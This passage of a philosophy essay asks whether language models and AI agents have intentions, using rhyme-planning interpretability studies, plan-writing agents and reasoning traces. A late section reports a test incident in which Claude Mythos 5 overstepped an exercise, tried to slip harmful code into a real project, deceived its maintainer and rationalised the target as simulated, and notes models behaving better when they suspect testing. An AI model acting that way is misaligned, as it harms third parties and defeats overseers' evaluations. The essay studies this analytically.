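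Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's lesson, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A table's limited behaviour does make it easier to detect. A table for one grid is useless on another, and 49 cells that can each be open or walled allow 2⁴⁹ layouts, or about 560 trillion. GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion adjustable numbers, too few to store a separate entry for each layout. Its success on freshly generated grids is therefore evidence that it does not work from a complete table. It could still rely on simple rules, such as moving towards the goal.

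For a role functionalist, behavioural tests can provide evidence of an intention but not proof. Each new situation that an agent handles makes it less likely that its behaviour comes from a lookup table or a simple rule, and more likely that some inner state plays the role of an intention. If the tests cover persistence and filtering as well as the pursuit of an outcome, a role functionalist can reasonably conclude that the agent has an intention without knowing which state realizes it. An interpretationist can rely on behaviour more directly because they don't require any such state.

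A realizer functionalist who judges each agent individually can draw the same conclusion about whether an intention exists, but can't tell from behaviour which state is the intention. On the population version, investigators need more evidence even to decide whether an intention exists. They have to find the state that usually plays the role in agents of this kind and check that this agent is in it, as the example of the retrained travel assistants showed. On the human-only version, they would have to compare the agent's inner states with a person's, no matter how well the agent found its way through the maze.

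## A language model that chooses a rhyme in advance

To identify which state of a system is its intention, researchers have to find a candidate state and change it. They have not yet been able to do this with brain scans, and Arghal and colleagues could not clearly link the map they decoded to their grid agent's moves. The best-known success concerns only the last word of a line of verse. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that one of its language models often represented possible words for the ending before it began the line, and that changing those representations changed the line.

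### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a separate pattern of activity for each token. A mechanism called attention lets the activity at one token depend on the activity at earlier tokens.

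Developers first train a language model to predict only the next token in existing texts, so planning would be surprising. The obvious way for it to write verse would be to improvise, choosing sensible words until the line is nearly over and only then looking for a rhyme. But the earlier words may leave no good rhyme. For example, it is hard to end a line on "rabbit" after "His hunger was a powerful".

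A model that worked out how a line would end could guess its middle words better, so training might favour planning. But the pressure to plan may be weak, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) mention in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, because during this training the model always continues from the correct text, even after a bad guess, and so never has to finish a line that it started badly.

### The carrot and the rabbit

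Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

A single neuron in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features activated which others and drew a diagram of how the model might have arrived at "rabbit".

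The diagram showed that features for the rhyme sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "grab it", before the second line began. The researchers then changed the original model's activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green". The same change at any other token had no effect.

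The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", and without "rabbit" the comparison disappeared. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One line with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

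The changes to the line are real effects in the original model, however accurately the replacement imitates it. But the replacement determined which features the researchers could see. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the replacement lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. Across all tasks, their diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The replacement also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

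### Testing other models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, devised two tests that researchers can run on open models. A feature is part of a plan for a later word if it passes both:

- **Future-token encoding.** The later word is among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes.
- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature early on changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text.

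If a feature passes the first test but has an effect only immediately before the later word appears, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues also had a "can't say" category for cases such as the later word already being in the prompt or suppression producing nonsense.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, completed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the very end, when clues from sound and theme combined. Two models therefore completed the same couplet with a rhyme, but only one planned it, so a couplet alone is poor evidence of an intention.

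The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which in Python requires an extra instruction after a comma. A feature for the "1" that identifies the second item was already active when the model was about to write the comma. The comma was, on a very small scale, a means to writing the "1", because suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead. The resulting program failed its test.

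Some earlier evidence for planning was weaker because it came from probes. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's activity while it processes a prompt encodes features of its upcoming response, and describes this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that if a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the model isn't planning.

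Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can decode a coming rhyme from activity that has little effect on the rhyme a model produces. In the largest models they tested from three families, a probe could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then copied that activity from one couplet into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines took on the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, so these models were not using the information at the line break. They kept attending to the last word of the first line instead.

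Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the Plan?*, concluding that planning of this kind is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models by taking the average difference in activity between two rhymes and adding it at a single token, either the line break or the last word before it. This changed the middle of the line as well as its end. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they left the activity unchanged, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model fill the gap. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

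Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter test to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the changed words in the middle of that line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models mostly began the second line without a plan and used the rhyme information from the first line only near the end. The largest model did plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" rather than "a" partly because features for "accountant" were already active.

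Part of this disagreement depends on where the researchers intervened. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line may only change which word the model tries to rhyme with. Someone who misheard "fright" as "frost" would also produce a different rhyme, whether or not they planned it. A change at the line break is better evidence, and it redirected the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in two models with one and two billion parameters, changes at the line break did nothing, and only changes at the last token before the rhyming word redirected the rhyme. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so the strongest models may plan much further ahead.

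### Five marks of an intention

A state can guide a line of verse without being an intention. The philosopher Iwan Williams compares such states with intentions in a paper, and describes the result as "mixed" in its abstract on PhilPeople. He explains the argument in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Drawing largely on Bratman, he lists five marks of an intention and applies them to two kinds of state.

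One candidate is the output feature, which promotes a particular output, as the "rabbit" feature does at the line break. The other is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues reported in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Todd and colleagues extracted a compact pattern of activity that represents the task, in this case finding opposites. When they added this pattern to a model's activity while it was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

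| Mark | What it requires | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to bring something about | Yes, with qualifications | Yes, with qualifications |
| Distance in time | It can concern later actions as well as immediate ones | To some extent | To some extent |
| Abstraction | It can leave details open | Fairly good evidence | Fairly good evidence |
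| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Weak | Weak |
| Place in planning | It prompts a search for means and constrains other intentions | Little direct evidence | Fairly strong evidence |

Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that both kinds of state can concern outputs at least ten tokens ahead. This is further ahead than a reflex would need, but much nearer than Ruth's train the next morning or a retirement planned for thirty years from now. Williams thinks the results don't rule out longer distances.

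Abstraction concerns how much an intention leaves open. An intention to get a well-paid job doesn't specify the job. The function vector for opposites is similarly abstract because it works for any word that has an opposite. However, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are almost unrelated when they come from differently formatted prompts, such as open questions and multiple choice. It also found other vectors that are more stable across formats. So a function vector may represent a task as it appears in one format, which would make it less abstract than it seems.

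The "rabbit" feature has a clearer role in planning than function vectors do. The need for a rhyme activated it, much as having a goal prompts a person to look for means, and it then constrained the words leading up to the rhyme. The original work on function vectors did not examine how the vectors affect one another.

Commitment is the mark that both candidates fit least well. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence what follows. Because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, the same line might end in "rabbit" seven times out of ten and in "habit" the other three. By contrast, someone who has decided to fly on Sunday doesn't have a 30% chance of flying on Saturday for no reason. Williams suspects that the problem is fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once and can do their task well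 by favouring one output over another without ever settling on it.

The random draw may matter less than this suggests. Once the model has written "like a starving", "habit" hardly fits any more, so the words already written help commit the model to "rabbit". There is still no evidence that a state in the model resists reconsideration. Researchers could test for this by making a slightly better rhyme available halfway through the line and seeing whether the model switches.

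Williams doubts that there is a clean yes or no answer to whether these states are intentions. This agrees with Lewis's view that the boundary between playing a role imperfectly and not playing it at all is vague. The "rabbit" state does two of the five jobs Bratman assigns to intentions, since it prompts means and controls conduct. It filters options only weakly, and it does not clearly settle the matter or resist reconsideration.

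### What makes a state directive

A belief that there is beer in the fridge and an intention to put beer there concern the same state of affairs. If the fridge is empty, someone with the belief should give it up, while someone with the intention should go and buy beer. Philosophers say that the two states have opposite directions of fit. The belief is descriptive, meaning that its function is to match how things are, while the intention is directive, meaning that its function is to change things to match it.

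This distinction helps with the models that keep attending to the first line. Their record that the line ended in "fright" is descriptive, and it would be wrong if the line had ended in "frost". The "rabbit" feature at the line break is a better candidate for a directive state. The word has not yet appeared in the poem, and it appears later partly because the feature is active.

However, the feature is directive because of how the rest of the model uses it at the line break, not because of its content, as a functionalist would expect. Lindsey and colleagues note that their "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. There it only represents what the text contains.

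Williams points out that philosophers use the word "job" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a state's job is whatever it contributes to the system's behaviour, and the "rabbit" feature clearly contributes to the line. In the stronger sense, its job is the effect it was selected for, as the heart's job is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A model trained only to predict existing texts never has to write anything during training, so training may have favoured the "rabbit" feature because it helped predict where a poet's line was going. Its influence on the model's own writing would then be a side effect. If developers also trained the model on its own output, the feature may have been selected for what it makes the model write. So in the stronger sense, some language models might have directive states and others might not.

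Nainani and colleagues found planning in a version of Gemma-2-2B that had not been trained to follow instructions, though it planned less well than the version that had. So training a model only to predict text can produce states that steer its output, and later training can refine them. The functional roles considered here consist of causes and effects, so the weaker sense is enough for them. Anyone who requires the stronger sense would have to study a model's training as well as its activity.

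A state's direction of fit may also change while the model is running. When a model processes a long prompt, it writes nothing until it reaches the end, so an output feature that becomes active early may only help it interpret the text. In the couplet, the line break was the last token of the prompt and the features there affected what the model wrote, so there is less reason to think they only helped it interpret the text.

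### Fallback plans and dispositions to act

Friedman and Duede call Williams's approach promising, but they question his verdict on commitment. People often keep a Plan B, and it can influence how they carry out Plan A. Ruth might buy a ticket that is also valid on the 8:10 in case she misses the 7:40, and still be committed to the 7:40. They suggest that an active rival to the chosen rhyme may likewise be a fallback rather than a sign of weak commitment.

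The comparison is fair except in what triggers the fallback. Ruth takes the 8:10 only if something goes wrong. If the model sometimes writes "habit" merely because of a random draw, then "habit" is a competing option, not a fallback. An experimenter could check by blocking "rabbit" in some runs and leaving it available in others. If "habit" is a fallback, the model should write it mainly when "rabbit" is blocked.

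Friedman and Duede's broader objection is that nobody can identify a mental state by examining an internal state in isolation. They use the example of belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what the lawyer says, so a probe might not distinguish them. But acceptance varies with the practical situation, while belief follows the evidence and stays the same across contexts, so an investigator has to vary the stakes and the evidence to tell them apart. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the prompts, the available tools, how much of the earlier conversation the model can use, and its training.

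They are right that a few couplets cannot establish a functional role. A role consists of what a state *typically* causes, and 25 poems are only a start. Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism. A model that planned ahead to write "an accountant" did not plan its couplets in the same way, so a plan in one task is weak evidence of plans in others. Friedman and Duede propose studying behaviour first and largely leaving aside whether language models have mental states. That approach suits someone who wants to predict what a model will do, but it is less helpful for attributing intentions, because Block's lookup machine and Gemma's improvised rhyme both show that good outputs can come from the wrong kind of process.

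Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also hold that having beliefs, desires and intentions requires dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They survey several theories of representation, including ones based on information, causes and structure, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. They leave open whether the models also have robust dispositions to act. Unlike Friedman and Duede, they see researchers' complete access to a model's internal activity as an advantage that partly makes up for limited evidence from behaviour.

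The "rabbit" state gives the model a disposition, but a narrow one that affects a handful of words and ends with the line. Ruth's intention accounts for the alarm, the platform and the breakfast she declines, and it would lead to many other actions if circumstances changed. For a broader test, an experimenter could start the second line with words that don't lead naturally to "rabbit" and see whether the model still ends it with "rabbit". The experimenter could also ask the model, before it writes anything, how the line will end, and check whether suppressing the "rabbit" features changes the answer.

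### What finding the state would prove

Whether or not the researchers think of themselves as functionalists, their search follows Lewis's method. It begins with a theory of what the state does, and then looks for a state that fits. For the couplet, the theory might say that there is a state x such that:

1. Processing a line that ends in "grab it" typically causes x.
2. x typically leads the model to write words that prepare for "rabbit".
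3. x typically causes the line to end in "rabbit".
4. x typically keeps other endings out of consideration.

Tracing and decoding can suggest a candidate for x, but only an intervention can show that the candidate has the effects listed. In this example, the "rabbit" activity at the line break fits the first three statements, but the influence of "habit" counts against the fourth.

If researchers found a state in some model that fitted all four in many kinds of text and also resisted reconsideration, they would have established the second premise of Lewis's argument, that a particular state occupies the role. They would not have established the first, which is about the meaning of the word "intention". A role functionalist also needs some state to play the role, so the finding would support both views equally. Having to work on one particular state doesn't show that having an intention is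 the same thing as being in that state. Someone who mends a mousetrap has to work on its particular spring, but it doesn't follow that being a mousetrap is the same thing as having that spring.

A realizer functionalist would still have to say exactly which state is the intention. They could better describe it as the "rabbit" feature being active at the position from which the model takes the end of its line, which is the kind of description Lewis gave for his calculators. Counting the feature's activity at any position would be too broad, since the feature is also active when the model processes a story about rabbits.

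On that description, the realizers in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B might count as the same kind of state, although the two networks differ in their details. The description is much less likely to cover what happens in a poet's brain, so on the human-only version the language models would probably have no intention to end on a given word. On the population version, the answer depends on how we group the models. In a group that included all the open models that Ma and Rui tested, activity at the line break would not typically control the rhyme, so a state there might not count as the intention even in Gemma-3-27B, where it does control the rhyme. The individual version avoids this result.

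## A language-model agent that writes down its plan

The "rabbit" state lasts for one line of verse. A language model's plans can last much longer if a program saves them as text and shows them to the model again later. Many language-model agents work this way. Their plans are as easy to read as the delivery robot's, but the rules for using them are not in the program's code, so what happens to a plan depends on how the model responds to it.

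### Beliefs and desires in plain English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent runs through the same cycle:

1. The program describes the agent's surroundings in English and saves the description in a file, the memory stream.
2. The language model rates how important each memory is and helps select the ones that bear on the present situation.
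3. The model draws general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's values and relationships.
4. Each day the model writes a detailed plan. The plan goes into the memory stream and shapes what the agent does, though the model can revise it as things happen.

One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in the plan.

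Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents that write down their plans have beliefs and desires on most theories of what these are. If beliefs and desires are dispositions to act and think, the agent has the right dispositions. If they are whatever states best make sense of behaviour, the agent's planning of a party is hard to explain unless it wants to hold one. If they are inner representations with the right causes and effects, the sentences in the agent's memory stream qualify, since they have meaning and affect what it does. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience.

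They are more cautious about functionalism, because they think it can't settle the question until someone specifies the role. Psychofunctionalists, who take the role from the science of human cognition, may deny that the agents have beliefs, since the agents are built so differently from people. Putnam's early version, which identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computer, doesn't settle whether they do. They think Lewis's version implies more or less directly that the agents have beliefs and desires, because the sentences "are designed to function in accordance with the platitudes of folk psychology".

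McDermott's warning about labels applies to the word "designed". The party is some evidence that these sentences work as intended, but the model's general knowledge of how people organise parties could also explain a single success.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not argue that these agents have intentions, so their argument needs extending. A written plan does at least two of Bratman's five jobs. It leads the agent to look for means, such as finding out what the guests want, and it controls what the agent does during the day. It also settles some questions in advance, but only while the model leaves the plan unchanged. It is less certain that the plan does the remaining jobs. The Smallville agents have nothing like the delivery robot's filter and override, so an agent turns down a conflicting invitation only if the program retrieves the plan and the model detects the conflict. The design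 also doesn't specify how good an alternative must be before the model rewrites the plan. The agents may well have intentions by Bratman's criteria, but an investigator would have to measure how firmly they keep them.

### Is the text the intention?

For a realizer functionalist, the obvious candidate for the party agent's intention is the sentence in its memory stream. The tests for the robot's plan store also apply to this sentence. If the sentence is the intention, changing "five o'clock" to "six o'clock" in the file should make the agent tell guests to come at six.

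Deleting the sentence is a less reliable test for this agent than it was for the robot. The memory stream still records that the agent has invited people and asked about activities, so the model could infer that a party is planned and write much the same plan again. The agent's behavior would then hardly change, even though the deleted sentence had been guiding it.

Two further tests would narrow down the realizer. Translating the plan into French would probably make little difference to a model that reads both languages, so the exact English words are probably not essential. A much weaker model given the same file, however, might forget the guests or ignore the plan. The best candidate for the realizer is therefore the content of the file as this model reads and uses it. The text does nothing between readings, but much of what Ruth's brain stores is also inactive while she sleeps.

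The written plan can also fail to be the realizer of the intention. A model might write a plan because its instructions ask for one, then choose its actions on other grounds. Researchers have looked for this kind of mismatch in the text models write while reasoning.

### A choice that settles early

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a choice forms in the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. The only model tested was GPT-OSS-20B, which was also the agent in Arghal and colleagues' grids. In this study, the model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a single 9 by 9 grid. At each step it received the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. It did not receive its reasoning from earlier steps, so nothing it wrote could serve as a plan for later ones.

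The "gap" in the title is the difference in expected value between the best move, given the agent's own beliefs and values, and the move it makes. Probes estimated where the model represented itself as being, and a second method inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. In an invented example from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 given the agent's uncertain beliefs, but it moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

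The moves therefore fitted the estimated beliefs better after reasoning, although the beliefs had become harder to read from the model's activity. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The timing results are more direct. For 1,276 decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed.

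- The preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before commitment.
- The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning.
- In 753 decisions the text contained an identifiable announcement of the final choice. The preference had settled before the announcement in 99.87% of these, typically 523 tokens earlier.

Most of the remaining text was not announcements. Before commitment, 68% of the sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the problem, while sentences that drew a conclusion rose from 1% to 12%. Much of the later text was therefore work on a problem whose answer no longer changed. That work might have been checking the answer or building a case for it. The labels can't be used to tell which, because the program that assigned them was unreliable at recognising checking.

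The second half of the reasoning may still affect the choice, because whether the model counts as committed at a given point depends on what happens later. Similarly, a football team that takes the lead at half-time and keeps it has not won at half-time. Okcu and colleagues also showed that text could still change the choice. They added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always came to prefer the second choice after this sentence. When the probability was 95% or more, it still did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases overall.

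A preference that gets harder to overturn as it strengthens looks a little like an intention that resists reconsideration. But the resistance is weak, because the added sentence contained no new fact about the grid. A traveller who had decided on a route would not usually abandon it because of a stray thought that another route was correct.

Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers could tell how decided the model was from its activity over the last few tokens, but pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing the activity over twelve tokens with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. So the written words are among the causes of the choice, and nobody has yet found a compact internal state that controls it.

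### If the decision comes before the stated reason

Suppose an agent decides halfway through its reasoning and only afterwards writes "I'll go left because the key is there." A role functionalist can say that it intended to go left from the moment some state began to play the role of an intention. The sentence reports this intention or results from it. A realizer functionalist who judges each agent individually has to identify the intention with something present at the earlier time, such as the text so far or the activity it produced in the model. The sentence came too late to be the intention. On the population version, the same holds if agents of that kind usually settle their choices early. On the human-only version, the timing matters only if the agent's state and a person's fall under the same description.

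None of this shows that the stated reason is false. A statement made later can correctly describe an earlier cause. Ruth, for example, might decide to take the 7:40 because it is cheap and not put this into words until a friend asks. Evidence would count against the stated reason if it showed that the agent would have gone left wherever the key was.

In some of the study's cases, the agent could report information that did not guide its move. In three decisions the agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly answered, when asked separately about the same grid, that the way was blocked. The preferred move changed during reasoning in 682 cases, and the accuracy of the model's answers about its surroundings changed at the same time in only 14 of them. As far as six simple questions could reveal, the model seldom changed its preferred move because it had noticed a mistake about the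 grid.

### What has the intention?

With Ruth it is obvious who intends to catch the train. A language-model agent offers several candidates, and they can come apart.

| Candidate | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The trained model | It serves many conversations at once, with conflicting plans |
| One conversation | A saved plan can outlast it |
| The persona, such as a cheerful travel assistant | It may be only a character that the model plays |
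| The model with its memory and tools | Its parts can be replaced one at a time |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) favours attributing the plan to a virtual instance of the model, or to a thread held together by the record of a conversation. The trained model is a poor candidate because it may be helping one customer book a flight while helping another cancel the same flight. The hardware is also a poor candidate because a company can run successive parts of one conversation on different machines. To avoid assuming that the system has a mind, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires.

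Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a rival account in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), in which the model plays characters and never quite settles on one. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it had not chosen one.

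Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, finds the role-play view incomplete, because role play ordinarily presupposes an agent playing the role. An actor who plays a murderer does not intend to kill but does intend to perform. If the model has no intentions at all, nothing in it corresponds to the actor. The view also fits tool-using agents badly. Hamlet's plans have effects only within the play, while a travel assistant's plan may result in the purchase of a real plane ticket, whether or not we regard the assistant as a character.

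The guessing game does show that the model lacks a commitment, but a memory can supply one. If the program makes the model write "piano" in a private file at the start and read the file before each answer, the model will probably name a piano every time. The commitment then belongs to the model and the file together, which is the kind of system Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have in mind.

I think a functionalist should attribute different intentions to different systems. An intention belongs to whatever system contains the state that plays the role and the parts that let it do so. An intention to complete a rhyme or make a single move belongs to one run of the model. If the agent saves a plan overnight and follows it the next day in a new conversation, the intention belongs to the larger system, which includes the model and the file. That system can survive the replacement of its model, as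 the bakery's plan could survive a change of manager, provided that the new model uses the file in much the same way.

### A conflict between word and deed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to slip harmful code into a stranger's software project and deceived its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports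 that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the test, the model wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character and so a fair target. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, the program periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary the model has written. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the situation.

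With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is very nearly the test of editing a plan store. The text about who the maintainer was could shape the model's answers but did not guide its actions, so it did not play the full role of a belief. The ban did guide the model's actions in most samples. The supposed belief that the target was simulated looks more like an excuse than a reason, because removing the grounds for it made no difference.

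Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and every one that appeared in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain the invalid arguments. They think the bias is probably towards completing the task but admit that their evidence is indirect.

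The model intended the attack as a means of completing its task. An investigator could check this by giving it the protected data and seeing whether it stopped. The results give no reason to think that it intended to harm anyone. It attacked equally often whether or not the text made clear that a real person would suffer, so the harm seems to be a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car in the garage fire. That hardly excuses the model, since it knew about the harm, just as Bob knew about the car.

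The researchers questioned the model in a separate continuation from the one in which it attacked. Whether the model contradicted itself therefore depends on whether the intention belongs to the trained model or to a single thread. The trained model condemned an act that it also carried out, but if each thread has its own intentions, one thread condemned the attack and another carried it out. The second description seems too lenient to me, because the threads shared everything up to the split, so the attacking thread had access to what the other could report. In other, clearer cases, the model raised the possibility of harm in its own reasoning and attacked anyway.

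Other models showed the same mismatch as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after seeing the same evidence that led them to call an attack harmful when asked. For three of the six, the mismatch was unclear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later models in 1% or fewer. The later models also recognised much more often that they were being tested for good conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. An agent that refrains only when it suspects a test has a different policy from one that always refrains, and so far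 the experiments can't distinguish the two.

### Measuring intention for accountability

Cases like this have led to proposals for measuring how far a system acts like something with intentions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose the Functional Intentionality Test, which scores behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** the system works towards a stable objective.
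- **Foresight:** it anticipates what its actions will lead to.
- **Volition:** it starts things without being prompted.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its means fit its ends, and its explanations fit its steps.

The average falls into one of five levels, and a higher level calls for closer supervision. The aim is practical, because AI systems can't bear legal liability, and the law may struggle to hold any person responsible when harm comes from a chain of actions that nobody specified. Developers can also deliberately lower a score, for instance by limiting how long an agent remembers its plans.

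Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal, and their only worked example, a program that drafts contracts, is hypothetical. Because the test averages its scores, a system with full marks on four dimensions and none for temporal commitment scores 16/5 = 3.2, which puts it on the second-highest level, though on Bratman's list a system that never keeps to a plan has no intentions. An agent whose explanations don't match its actions, as in the AISI test, would lose points for coherence and might therefore receive less supervision when it may need more.

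A functionalist would add that the scores measure only behaviour, so Block's lookup machine could score highly. That matters less for supervision than for claims about minds. A regulator deciding whether a human must approve an agent's purchases can act on how persistently the agent pursues goals, without knowing which state is responsible.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and other researchers at AISI, warns against attributing intentions too quickly on the basis of such behaviour. It compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the earlier researchers read too much human psychology into the animals, relied on striking anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were testing. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, once signed "water" and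 "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed first for the water and then for the bird. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) adds that people attribute goals and fears even to moving triangles, and that fluent language strengthens this tendency.

The original incident was an anecdote of this kind, one alarming transcript among many. The follow-up was much better because it varied the evidence, repeated the runs and compared several models. "Motivated reasoning" is still a term from human psychology, and the model may simply have continued a course that its summary already described. The 100 scenarios are some evidence against this explanation, since their summaries described failed attempts at the task and Mythos 5 still often turned to outsiders.

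The warning and the measurement proposal conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. When deciding how closely to supervise an agent, overestimating its intentions causes some delay and inconvenience, but underestimating them could do much more harm. Overestimating is the more serious mistake when someone accuses a system of scheming or tries to shift the blame for harm from a company to its software. In those cases, the investigator should not rely on a high score alone, but should also change the agent's plan or circumstances and see whether its conduct changes accordingly.
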